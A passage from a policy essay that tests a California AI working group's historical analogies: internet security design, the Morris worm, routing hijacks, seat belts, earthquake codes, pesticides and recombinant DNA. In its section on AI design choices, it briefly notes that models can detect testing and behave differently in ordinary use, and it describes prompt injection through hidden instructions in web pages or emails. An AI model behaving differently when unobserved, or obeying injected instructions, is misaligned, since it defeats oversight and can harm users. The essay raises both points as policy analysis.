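The first goal shaped the design most. Routers, which Clark's paper calls gateways, forward each packet of data without keeping any essential record of the conversation it belongs to. The computers at either end keep track of what has arrived and resend what has not, so a router can fail without ending the conversation. But the network then depends on those computers to behave correctly, because the routers have no records that would reveal one that misbehaves. Clark writes that the designers anticipated this problem and had no idea how to approach it. They accepted it because the early experiments involved only a few versions of the software,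 which they could control.

Bommasani and colleagues write that the early choices "optimized for systems acting in isolation, not as part of interconnected networks". For the network itself this is backwards, since the project's main goal was to join separate networks. Clark notes that a single unified network might have survived failures better, and that the designers gave this up to include existing networks.

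The phrase fits the individual computers much better. Programmers wrote most of their software for people who shared a machine and more or less knew each other, and the internet then exposed that software to strangers. The working group draws the lesson that AI systems now operating separately may later interact across networks. The history of those computers, though not that of the protocols, supports this sensible worry.

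### Encryption in the 1970s

In an interview quoted by Bibliobytes (2015), Clark recalled that the designers knew untrustworthy people existed and "thought we could exclude them". That was a reasonable assumption for a network of universities and military contractors, but not after the public joined. The historian Janet Abbate said of the designers, "They thought they were building a classroom, and it turned into a bank" (quoted in CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity*).

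Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, who invented TCP/IP, might have built in encryption, which makes data unreadable without the right key. DARPA (2025) dates the first working version of their protocol to 1975, at Stanford. That year Cerf began designing a secure version with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and code-breaking agency. According to Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, the only suitable equipment was classified, so Cerf could not use it in a public network. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets two parties communicate secretly without first meeting to share a key, but Cerf regarded it at the time as speculative mathematics.

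Cerf also gave a less flattering reason in an interview reprinted in The Herald's *Internet born with two big flaws, says founding "father" Cerf*. He said he had been working on the project for five years and wanted to get it built and see whether it worked. A third explanation, in KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, is that the NSA resisted encrypting TCP/IP in 1978.

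All three may be true, but they have different implications for policy. If the technology wasn't ready, no law could have produced a secure public network in 1975. If the NSA stood in the way, the government could have decided otherwise, but that was unlikely given that it later restricted exports of encryption.

The Defense Department did get encryption for itself. Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) draws on the historian Bradley Fidler, who describes a parallel network for defence and intelligence users. Work on its encryption started in 1973, and the system was running by 1976. In 1983 the military took its computers off the ARPANET because it saw the growing network as a security risk. Secure networking was therefore possible for a customer with classified equipment and a closed list of members. After the military left, the customer with the strongest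 reason to demand better security no longer depended on the part of the network civilians used.

Engineers had built an encryption device for the ARPANET too, which they placed between the computer and the network. Yost, in *Computer Security, Part 2*, summarises research by Quinn DuPont and Fidler showing that this placement set a pattern for later tools. The pattern helps explain why encryption proved fairly easy to add afterwards. A browser and a website can encrypt their traffic without involving the networks between them. Browsers gained this ability in the mid-1990s. Around 2016, about half the pages loaded in Google's Chrome were encrypted, and within several years the share passed 90%, helped by free certificates and browser warnings about unencrypted sites. Cerf told his interviewer that security "is retrofittable into the internet", which the record supports in the case of encryption.

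### Routing and the trouble with fixing it

The internet consists of more than 75,000 separately run networks, belonging to phone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver data to, and the neighbours pass this on. The protocol for these announcements, the Border Gateway Protocol, dates from 1989 and does not check whether a network has the right to the addresses it announces. Clark had noted a year earlier that routers run by different organisations exchanged routing information although they "do not completely trust each other".

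In February 2008, the government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced a block of 256 addresses inside the block of 1,024 that YouTube was announcing, intending to discard Pakistani users' requests for the site. Its international carrier passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the one that covers the smaller block because it is more specific. Networks on every continent therefore sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan, and much of the world lost the site for about two hours. Pakistan Telecom did this by mistake, but in 2018 thieves deliberately used the same method to divert traffic meant for one of Amazon's services and steal about $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

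The main fix relies on digital signatures. An organisation that holds a block of addresses signs a public statement naming the network that may announce it and the smallest piece that network may announce. The regional registries that hand out addresses vouch for the signature. Other networks can then check each announcement against the signed statements and drop it if it conflicts with them. If YouTube had signed such a statement, Pakistan Telecom's announcement would have conflicted with it on both points, because it came from the wrong network and covered too small a piece.

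Engineers finished the basic standards for this system in 2012. The share of routes with a signed statement passed half in May 2024 and has kept growing slowly, probably to about three in five by 2026. Most of the largest international carriers now drop announcements that conflict with a statement, but many smaller networks do not check. The system also covers only the origin of a route, so a network can still falsely claim to be one step away from YouTube. A 2017 standard would catch this by having every network along the path sign the announcement, but almost no networks use it.

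Adoption has been slow because each participant depends on the others. Suppose 60% of address holders have signed and, independently, 40% of networks check. A given network will then reject a given false announcement only 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). The real system does better, because a large carrier that checks also protects the customers behind it. But the first adopters gained nothing until some organisations had signed and some networks were checking. In 2024, 35 years after the protocol appeared, the Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring the biggest American broadband providers to write plans for securing their routing.

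This is the best example of path dependence in the internet's history, and the working group doesn't use it. Internet addresses are another good example. In the mid-1970s, engineers proposed variable-length addresses, which would have let the network grow indefinitely. The designers chose a fixed length because the routers of the time would have struggled to read variable-length ones quickly. That gave about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than there are people. The replacement dates from the 1990s, but roughly half of Google's users still reach it through the old system.

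### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, used a computer at MIT to release a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. *A Flaw In The Design* (Timberg, 2015) reports that Clark was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news came. By the next morning, computers at universities and research laboratories across the United States had slowed drastically.

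Eugene Spafford at Purdue University, and Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis at MIT, analyzed copies of the worm and published detailed accounts within months. The worm exploited a programming error in a service that reported who was logged in to a machine, and a testing feature that many sites had left switched on in their mail software. It also guessed weak passwords and used arrangements that let users move between machines without logging in again. It ran so many copies of itself that the computers had no capacity left for other work, though it did not delete anything.

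Bommasani and colleagues call the 1988 Morris worm "the world's first computer worm", but researchers at Xerox had published a paper six years earlier on worms they ran on their laboratory's network. Morris intended his worm to spread but misjudged how many copies it would make, although in a newspaper account that Bommasani and colleagues cite, he had not intended it to replicate. The worm checked whether a machine already held a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive answer to block it, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. Copies tried the same machines far more often than he expected, so duplicates soon accumulated. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the clogged network delayed it until it was of little use.

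The report says the worm hit 5–10% of computers connected to the internet. The usual figure behind this estimate, 6,000 of about 60,000 computers, is little better than a guess. In 1989, the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at MIT. Someone had then applied that proportion to the whole internet, though MIT probably had a higher share of vulnerable computers. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the network estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000, or roughly 2–5%.

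The worm is poor evidence of weaknesses locked into the internet's design, because it ran on only two families of computer, made by Sun and Digital, with a version of the Unix operating system from Berkeley. Other machines used the same internet protocols and were not infected. The protocols transmitted the worm, but they were not the weakness it exploited. Programmers at Berkeley began sending out repairs within a day. Bommasani and colleagues write that the vulnerabilities "remained" after Morris's case ended, but administrators could fix the ones the worm used in an afternoon.

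A broader version of the claim is more defensible. The error in the login service was one that is easy to make in the programming language C, which lets a program write more data into a space than the space can hold. Programmers have written an enormous amount of software in C and its descendants. In 2019 Microsoft reported that memory-handling errors accounted for about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year. Safer languages exist, but rewriting old software in them is slow and expensive, so this early choice has persisted, although it concerns how people write programs rather than how the internet connects them.

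The legal aftermath also fits the working group's lesson poorly. In January 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. Bommasani and colleagues cite this as evidence that courts fill the gap when there is no "targeted legislation", but Congress had passed the act specifically to address computer crime in 1986, two years before the worm. The actual gap was that no law required the companies and universities that supplied the faulty software to make it secure, and Morris's prosecution did not change that.

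Within weeks of the attack, DARPA funded a new emergency response centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. It collected reports of security flaws, warned the people affected and coordinated repairs. Many countries later set up similar teams. Bommasani and colleagues leave CERT out of their account of the worm, although it is a close precedent for the AI incident reporting they later recommend and would have supported their case.

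### Two sets of figures

Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article as evidence that experts were calling for internet security early. The article reports 339 computer crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. Theodore Linden wrote it at the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, which also issued it that year as *Operating System Structures to Support Security and Reliable Software*. Linden took the figures from conversations with one man, Robert Courtney, who said he could not make the details public. Most of the crimes were simple frauds by employees with access to financial records, such as a clerk who directed payments to a dummy company. Linden states that none of the crimes had exploited weaknesses in an operating system. They also had nothing to do with the internet, which barely existed.

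The working group also lists "decreasing hardware costs" among the measures Linden suggested, but he was observing that falling costs were making better security affordable. He proposed dividing software into small parts, each with access only to what it needs, so that a fault in one part does little harm elsewhere. This proposal would have been better for the working group to quote, since it was a sound structural reform that most of the industry took decades to adopt.

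Bommasani and colleagues also give figures for the current cost of insecurity. They write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", and in the next sentence they put losses to consumers at 0.9–4.1% of GDP. These cannot both be right, because 1% of American GDP is hundreds of billions of dollars. Their source is NIST, the bureau's successor, which estimated that businesses, not consumers, lost $168 billion to $770 billion in 2016.

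The range is wide because 77% of the surveyed businesses did not respond. The low figure assumes that these businesses lost nothing, while the high figure assumes that they lost as much as those that replied. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) found that worldwide estimates run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and that few people have checked how reliable they are.

Even a perfect estimate of cybercrime would not measure the harm caused by the internet's early design, because much of the total comes from stolen passwords, fraudulent invoices and people who click on the wrong link. These crimes would happen even on a network with flawless protocols. In the report's other example, the 2015 theft of millions of federal personnel and security clearance records, the intruders also got in with stolen login details, which belonged to a contractor.

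### Whether the early choices were mistakes

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether early choices can trap people with a bad technology. In 1985 Paul David of Stanford used the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a layout that survived because typists had learned it and employers had bought it. His colleague W. Brian Arthur worked out the mathematics in a 1989 paper. Suppose some buyers naturally prefer technology A to technology B, and each earlier adopter of a technology makes it more valuable to the next buyer. Those who prefer A will still choose B once

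*n*_B − *n*_A > (*a* − *b*) / *r*

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of existing users, *a* and *b* are what the technologies are worth to these buyers without any other users, and *r* is the value that each existing user adds. If A is worth 10, B is worth 8 and each user adds 0.5, they switch when B is more than four users ahead. From then on everyone chooses B and its lead only grows. Which technology gets ahead can depend on who happened to buy first, so the winner may be the one with less potential.

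Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the keyboard story was a fable. The best evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from a wartime Navy study in which August Dvorak may have taken part, and a 1956 government test found no advantage that would justify retraining typists. In a later paper, they distinguished three situations that people often confuse. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may look regrettable now, although nobody could have known better then. Or it may be worse than an alternative that people could have identified at the time and that was worth the trouble of switching to. Only the last is a failure that better policy could have prevented, and they thought it was rare.

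Leaving encryption out of the first protocols looks regrettable but excusable, given the state of public technology in 1975. The fixed addresses were a compromise with slow hardware. Routing security is the strongest candidate for a real failure. By 1989 digital signatures were more than a decade old, and Steven Bellovin of Bell Labs published a paper that year describing how false routing information could divert traffic. Checking signatures would still have burdened routers at the time, so a mandate in 1989 might have been premature. The delay is much harder to excuse by the late 1990s, when commercial traffic was growing rapidly and researchers had working designs for secure routing.

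Some of the people involved doubt that an earlier effort would have worked. David Crocker, who began working on networks in the early 1970s, called it "silly" to think that engineers could have solved these problems 30 or 40 years ago when they don't know how to solve them today. Clark is less certain. He wrote in 2013 that he could not tell whether the poor tools for managing routes were due to bad design or the difficulty of the task. This uncertainty makes any claim of lock-in harder to support, since a weakness can also last for decades because nobody knows how to remove it.

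The network had nonetheless been easier to change when it was small. On 1 January 1983 the managers of the ARPANET made every computer on it switch to TCP/IP, which they could do because there were only a few hundred. By the time of the worm, the internet had about 60,000 computers, and nobody could order them all to switch. Dave Farber, another of the internet's pioneers, made the same point in Scientific American's *Dave Farber, Internet's "Grandfather," Seeks to Cut Through Fog of Cyberwar*. He said that even with a secure network and operating system to offer, there would be millions of existing machines that nobody could refit.

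The federal government tried to steer the internet towards a different design. According to CircleID (2019), a project called SDNS set out in the 1980s to build a secure alternative, and one of its standards became part of a federal networking profile in 1989. From 1990, federal agencies had to buy equipment that followed this profile, which used protocols that competed with TCP/IP. Many agencies kept using TCP/IP because it already worked and came free with their computers, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. CircleID also traces IPsec, now a common way of encrypting internet traffic, to SDNS.

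Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and senior adviser to the working group, raises a different objection to designing for security from the start. Bommasani and colleagues take most of their account of the worm from his book *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). Zittrain calls the internet and the personal computer "generative", meaning that anyone can use them to make something their designers never expected. A network that admitted only approved programs would have stopped the Morris worm, but it might well have also stopped the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee released in 1991 without needing permission from network operators.

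Zittrain wanted security measures that would preserve openness, because he feared that viruses and worms would drive people towards locked-down devices whose makers decide what may run on them. He suggested, for example, letting people run risky software in a walled-off part of their computer. His argument therefore counts against some measures much more than others. Signing routes doesn't stop anyone from inventing a new service. According to Xconomy, computer scientists were debating as early as 1972 whether to require every sender to identify itself. That would have made many crimes easier to trace, but it would also have exposed dissidents and whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the early decisions brought enormous benefits, but they don't ask how much of the benefit came from the same openness that caused the harm.

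### Which AI design choices could last

The working group concedes that AI differs from the internet because developers can test models in isolation and have more control over how people use them, but says that the principle of acting in advance applies equally. These differences matter more than the working group allows, because a company that finds a flaw in a model running on its own servers can change the model for every customer overnight, and nobody could do this for the internet's routers. Developers also change the training data, the safety training and the model itself with each new version, and may release several versions in a year. A bad choice about any of these can do serious harm while it lasts, but it rarely constrains the next model.

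Both advantages have limits. Bommasani and colleagues note elsewhere that models can often tell when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a laboratory may not do so in ordinary use. A company loses control over deployment when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can keep a copy and no one can recall the model. Developers can still build safer models afterwards. The working group counts two models released this way, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, as frontier models.

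Lock-in like that in routing is most likely where many organisations must follow the same convention. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly use shared protocols to reach outside tools and data. Anthropic published one such protocol, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. The first version had no standard way for a tool to check whether an agent had permission to use it. The developers added one in March 2025, when the protocol was still easy to change. The same change takes much longer once thousands of companies have built products on a protocol.

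Every generation of language models so far has shared another weakness. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email and the model may follow them. Developers have reduced the problem without eliminating it. This looks more like Crocker's case than Arthur's, because companies would switch to a design without the flaw if one worked as well. A law ordering them to remove the flaw would accomplish little, but one could limit what agents may do while it remains.

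The case for early rules is stronger for protections that already exist but are useful only when nearly everyone adopts them. One example is a reliable way to identify the company or person an agent is acting for. A bank gains little from checking agents' credentials if few agents carry them. Legislators could require this identification for certain transactions, such as payments, and let engineers choose the format. That would avoid the mistake of the 1990 purchasing rule, which tied federal agencies to one set of protocols just as the rest of the world was settling on another.

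## Seat belts, building codes and pesticides: the report's examples of rules that worked

After three long cases in which governments acted late or weakly, Bommasani and colleagues add three short ones to show that a government can regulate an industry without crippling it. They write that the rules on seat belts, buildings and pesticides "supported both innovation and public trust". This is largely true of seat belts and building codes but less true of pesticides. The cases are much weaker evidence for regulating early, because legislators adopted most of these rules after people had died or buildings had collapsed.

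### Seat belts and the interlock

In 1959 the Swedish carmaker Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, which holds the chest and hips, and let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Several American states began requiring front belts in new cars in the early 1960s. Congress passed a national car safety law in 1966, a year after the campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. A federal standard required belts in new cars from 1968. By then, about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year.

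The 1968 federal standard allowed separate lap and shoulder belts, which were a nuisance to fasten, as well as Volvo's design, but the working group writes as if it required Volvo's. The group also conflates two kinds of law. The federal standard made manufacturers install belts, while state laws, starting with New York's in 1984, made people wear them. The 1984 poll the group cites, in which 65% of Americans opposed mandatory belt laws, was about wearing belts.

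Seat belts did little good while people left them unbuckled. Observers in six urban areas found that only 23% of drivers wore one in 1972 cars that had no reminder, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a history of attempts to raise belt use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets car safety standards, preferred devices such as air bags that work without any effort from the driver. When these were delayed, it required all 1974 models to have an interlock as a stopgap, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up.

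NHTSA had paid for only one trial, in rental cars, and a third of the drivers in it said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. The interlock worked at first: in the six urban areas, 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that had only a buzzer and a light. But it stopped people from moving a car even a few feet without buckling up, and many owners disabled it. After a flood of angry letters, the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*.

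In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The agency instead required a reminder of four to eight seconds. When it tested this in rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder buckled up, compared with 12.8% without it. The standard nevertheless stayed in force for decades. *Seat belts*, Kidd's review for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that reminders lasting at least 100 seconds raise belt use by about a third among people who buckle up only some of the time. Federal rules will require persistent reminders in the front seats from September 2028.

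The working group does not mention the interlock, though it is the best evidence for one of the group's own lessons, that a safety rule should not interfere with what a product is for. The episode also shows a risk of acting too fast, since the backlash deprived NHTSA of both the interlock and a milder device that would have saved lives.

### The laws that made people buckle up

In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, ordered manufacturers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, starting with the 1987 models. She offered to drop the requirement if states covering two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. The car industry, which had resisted belts in the 1960s, now lobbied hard for laws requiring people to wear them. The states missed Dole's target, so manufacturers had to install the devices. By 1992 state seat belt laws covered 93% of the population.

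Seat belt use rose from 14% in 1983, according to Kidd, to 91.3% in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). Publicity alone had achieved little in the 1960s and 1970s, so the laws and their enforcement probably account for most of the increase. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69% elsewhere. By 2025 the gap had shrunk to about three points. New Hampshire still has no seat belt law for adults.

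Bommasani and colleagues put the number of lives saved by seat belts at over 8,900 a year across four decades. They probably took this from NHTSA's estimate of 374,276 lives from 1975 through 2017. Dividing by 42 gives 8,911, but the period covers 43 years, so the average is about 8,700. The error is trivial, but the average doesn't show how much the number grew as more people buckled up, reaching an estimated 14,955 in 2017. For 2019, NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* (2023) put the figure at just over 14,600, while a newer federal model, which Kidd cites, gives 20,443. The true number is uncertain by several thousand a year, though it is large on any estimate.

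Such estimates start from the number of people who died while wearing seat belts. A lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%. If 100 belted people die, about 182 would have died without belts (100 ÷ 0.55), so belts saved about 82.

### Whether belts made drivers careless

That calculation assumes people would have had the same crashes without belts. The economist Sam Peltzman had already challenged this assumption in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), arguing that drivers who feel safer take more risks. He compared actual road deaths with an estimate of what they would have been without the safety rules of the 1960s, and found no benefit. He concluded that fewer occupants died in each crash, but that there were more crashes and pedestrians suffered some of the added harm.

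If belts cut a driver's risk of dying in a crash by 45%, belted drivers would need to have 82% more crashes of the same severity to cancel out their own protection. A smaller increase would bring total road deaths back to their earlier level, because belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists. Suppose 80 of every 100 people killed on the roads are in cars and 20 are on foot or on bicycles. If everyone in a car starts wearing a belt, deaths fall to 64 (80 × 0.55 + 20), so crashes would have to rise by 56% to bring the total back to 100.

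Peltzman's critics found nothing close to that. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) cited other research that found belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) did find some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. State belt laws later allowed a cleaner test because states passed them in different years. Pedestrian deaths did not noticeably rise when the laws took effect. Peltzman was right to consider how people would respond to a rule, but he was wrong about seat belts.

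The economic record is also favourable. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, estimated that the safety features covered by federal standards cost just over $1 trillion between 1968 and 2019, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. They estimated savings of $3.7 trillion on expenses such as medical care, lost work and property damage, and total benefits of $17.3 trillion when lost quality of life was included. They work for the agency that wrote the standards, but even the $3.7 trillion estimate could be far too high and still exceed the cost.

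They also separated the benefits of the rules from those of manufacturers' voluntary changes, and credited the rules with 63% of the net benefits. That split is stronger support for the working group's claim that regulation and innovation can coexist than anything in its own account of seat belts. Carmakers often developed safety features first, and the rules then spread them to every car.

### California's earthquake codes

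Bommasani and colleagues illustrate building codes with household stairs and with railings that keep toddlers from falling. They cite California's workplace safety regulations for both, but a toddler could easily fit through the nine-inch gap they give for railings. The state's residential code generally limits such gaps to less than four inches. Earthquake rules are a better example because their history is well documented and they address a rare but catastrophic danger.

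A few Californian cities adopted building rules for earthquakes after a destructive one in Santa Barbara in 1925, and a 1927 model code included some in an optional appendix. On 10 March 1933 an earthquake at Long Beach killed about 120 people and wrecked dozens of brick schools. It struck just before six in the evening, when the classrooms were almost empty. A month later the state passed the Field Act, which required state engineers to approve the design of new public schools and inspectors to watch their construction. The Riley Act soon set weaker requirements for most other new buildings.

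Engineers express the basic requirement as a sideways force that a building must withstand:

*V* = *C* × *W*

Here *W* is the building's weight and *C* is a fraction set by the code. The Riley Act set *C* at 2%, so a building that weighed 1,000 tons had to resist a sideways push of 20 tons. Modern codes calculate *C* for each building. For a fairly low one, it is roughly the expected strength of shaking, as a fraction of gravity, multiplied by an importance factor and divided by a factor for how far the frame can bend without breaking. If the shaking is 1.0, the importance factor is an ordinary 1 and the frame is very flexible steel rated 8, *C* is 12.5% and the force is 125 tons. A hospital has an importance factor of 1.5, which raises the force to about 188 tons. Engineers also calculate a frame's strength differently now, so the rules have tightened less than these numbers imply, but the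 increase is still large.

Most of the later changes also followed disasters. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 killed about 65 people, most of them in a veterans' hospital built before the codes, and ruined the new Olive View hospital. The state then passed a law on hospital construction and another against building homes across active faults. The rebuilt Olive View survived the Northridge earthquake of 1994 with its frame intact, but burst pipes forced the staff to evacuate the patients. Legislators responded by requiring hospitals to be able to keep working after an earthquake, most of them by 2030.

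No school built under the Field Act has collapsed in an earthquake. No pupil has died in an earthquake in one of these schools either, but that is weaker evidence because the worst earthquakes since 1933 struck outside school hours. An earthquake in Armenia in 1988 killed at least 25,000 people, while the Northridge earthquake in California, which was about as strong and hit a much larger urban area, killed about 60. Building quality explains much of that difference, but so do the time of day, the soil and the speed of rescue. A 2003 earthquake in central California allows a closer comparison, between buildings in the same town. In Paso Robles, an old brick building that its owner had not yet strengthened partly collapsed and killed two women, while strengthened brick buildings held up much better.

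Earthquake resistance usually adds only a few percent to the price of a new building, since the frame is a modest share of that price. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that modern earthquake provisions save about $12 for every dollar they cost. Strengthening existing buildings is much more expensive. In research for California's hospital association, RAND estimated that meeting the state's 2030 earthquake safety deadline for hospitals would cost $34 billion to $143 billion. The difference in cost between new and existing buildings is good evidence for the working group's view that safety is cheaper when it is part of the original design.

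The group notes that homes still get built under strict codes, but those codes add to the cost of building in a state with a severe housing shortage. Most economists blame the shortage mainly on limits on where and how densely people may build. On 30 June 2025, less than two weeks after the working group published its report, Newsom signed a law that froze most changes to residential building standards until 2031. The law made exceptions for emergencies and left the existing earthquake rules in place. The state evidently still considered building codes worth having, but did not think every addition was worth its cost.

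### Pesticides

A company cannot sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it. The company pays for studies of the chemical's toxicity and of what happens to it in soil and water. EPA then decides whether normal use would cause "unreasonable adverse effects", a test that weighs the harm against the benefit to farmers. A 1996 law set a stricter standard for residues in food. California's Department of Pesticide Regulation must also approve products sold in the state. (Bommasani and colleagues credit this work to the state's toxic substances department, which mainly handles hazardous waste.)

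To set a safe dose, toxicologists usually find the highest dose that doesn't harm laboratory animals and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate up to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. The EPA may divide by ten again to protect children.

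EPA must review each pesticide at least every 15 years. It can also register a product conditionally while the company finishes some of the studies, or allow an unapproved use for a limited time when a state reports an emergency such as a sudden infestation. Bommasani and colleagues praise this flexibility, but EPA has managed it poorly. Congress's Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that EPA could not reliably say how many conditional registrations it had granted or whether companies had sent in the missing studies. In 2018 EPA's inspector general found that the agency had no measure of how well its emergency exemptions protected health and the environment.

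The weed killer DCPA, which growers used on broccoli and onions, shows what such gaps can lead to. In January 2013 EPA told the manufacturer to supply several studies, including one on whether the chemical disturbed the thyroid in fetuses. The company delivered that study in 2022, six years late. It showed harm at low doses, and EPA estimated that some pregnant farm workers might be getting up to 20 times the safe amount. EPA suspended DCPA in August 2024, its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. The company had been free to sell the product until August 2023, when EPA suspended it for about three months over other missing data, so it lost little by delaying. Automatic suspension after a missed deadline would have given the company a reason to finish the study.

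Regulators can also be slow to act after evidence of harm has emerged. In 2007 environmental groups asked EPA to ban chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that researchers had linked to harm to children's brains. The agency refused in 2017, then banned it on food in 2021 after a court ordered it to decide. Another court overturned the ban in 2023. California ended nearly all use in 2020, which it could do because federal law lets states ban a pesticide, although they may not require a different label. For most of the period after 1965, states were not as free to regulate cigarette advertising.

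The working group also admires the mix of fines and financial support, citing a round of $1.9 million in state grants for safer pest control as an example of the support. California's farms took in $59.4 billion in 2023, so the grants came to about three cents for every $1,000 of sales. Grants that small may pay for some useful research, but they cannot change how most farmers work.

### Rules made before the harm

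Bommasani and colleagues say their short cases show that rules can do good when matched to "scientifically validated or widely hypothesized harms". Most of the harms behind these laws were already well established. Car crashes had killed more than a million Americans before Congress acted in 1966. Congress strengthened pesticide law in 1972, ten years after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* described the damage that DDT and similar chemicals were doing to wildlife.

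The Field Act comes closer to early action. Legislators had seen schools collapse and could imagine hundreds of children dying if the earthquake had struck a few hours earlier. A near miss like this can be almost as informative as a disaster if people hear about it, which is one reason to favour the incident reporting that the working group recommends for AI. Los Angeles went a little further in 1981, when it ordered the owners of about 8,000 old brick buildings to strengthen or demolish them. The buildings were still standing, but engineers knew from the 1933 earthquake how similar ones would fail.

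Pesticide registration is the clearest example. Congress created the modern system in response to known damage, but the system applies to each new chemical before farmers use it. Scientists at Dow and Shell found in the 1950s that the pesticide DBCP shrank the testicles of rats, and they published the result in 1961. DBCP stayed on the market until 1977, when workers at a factory in Lathrop, California, discovered that many of them had become sterile. A regulator who took the rat studies seriously could have prevented these injuries.

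This makes pesticide registration a much better precedent than seat belts for testing AI models before release. But registration depends on toxicologists being able to estimate a safe dose for people, roughly by dividing a dose that was safe for rats by 100, and AI researchers have no equivalent method. Its successes are also hard to count, because when a company abandons a chemical after a bad test result, nobody falls ill and the decision rarely makes the news. It is just as hard to tell how often early caution was a mistake, since keeping a harmless and useful product off the market rarely makes the news either.

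## Cases the report left out: early rules that failed, were relaxed or were not needed

The California report's three long cases all involve warnings that proved right, so they cannot show how often warnings are right. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings about new technologies, governments ignore them all, and 20 prove right. Historians will mostly write about the 20, because those cases left victims, lawsuits and archives. A legislator who reads their books will conclude that ignored warnings come true, although the next warning has only a one-in-five chance of being right.

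One chance in five may still be enough. An early rule is worth its cost when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm the rule would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the rule. If *p* is 20%, the harm must be more than five times the cost. Tobacco and climate change say a good deal about *H*. To estimate *p* one needs false alarms as well as true ones, and to estimate *C* one needs rules that went wrong.

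Writers on AI often leave out cases where early rules failed, were relaxed or were not needed. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, cites tobacco and other products whose makers misled the public, and sees "no reason to assume the AI industry is different". The Internet Governance Project wrote in *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) that a presumption that neural networks are dangerous "still hangs heavily over the draft report". Bommasani and colleagues counted the commenters' request for examples of policy failures among the "valuable alternative perspectives" they received, but list no such case among their changes.

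### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and on splicing DNA from tumour viruses into them.

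Universities and companies observed the pause, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. No law required them to, and nobody had fallen ill. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work and to match the precautions to the estimated danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines that followed this approach. The guidelines set four levels of containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

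The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and NIH could change them without asking Congress. It soon had reason to relax them, as researchers found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* did poorly in the human gut. In one test, they fed mice bacteria containing the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become infected. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval. As far as anyone knows, no epidemic has come from the kinds of work the 1974 letter postponed.

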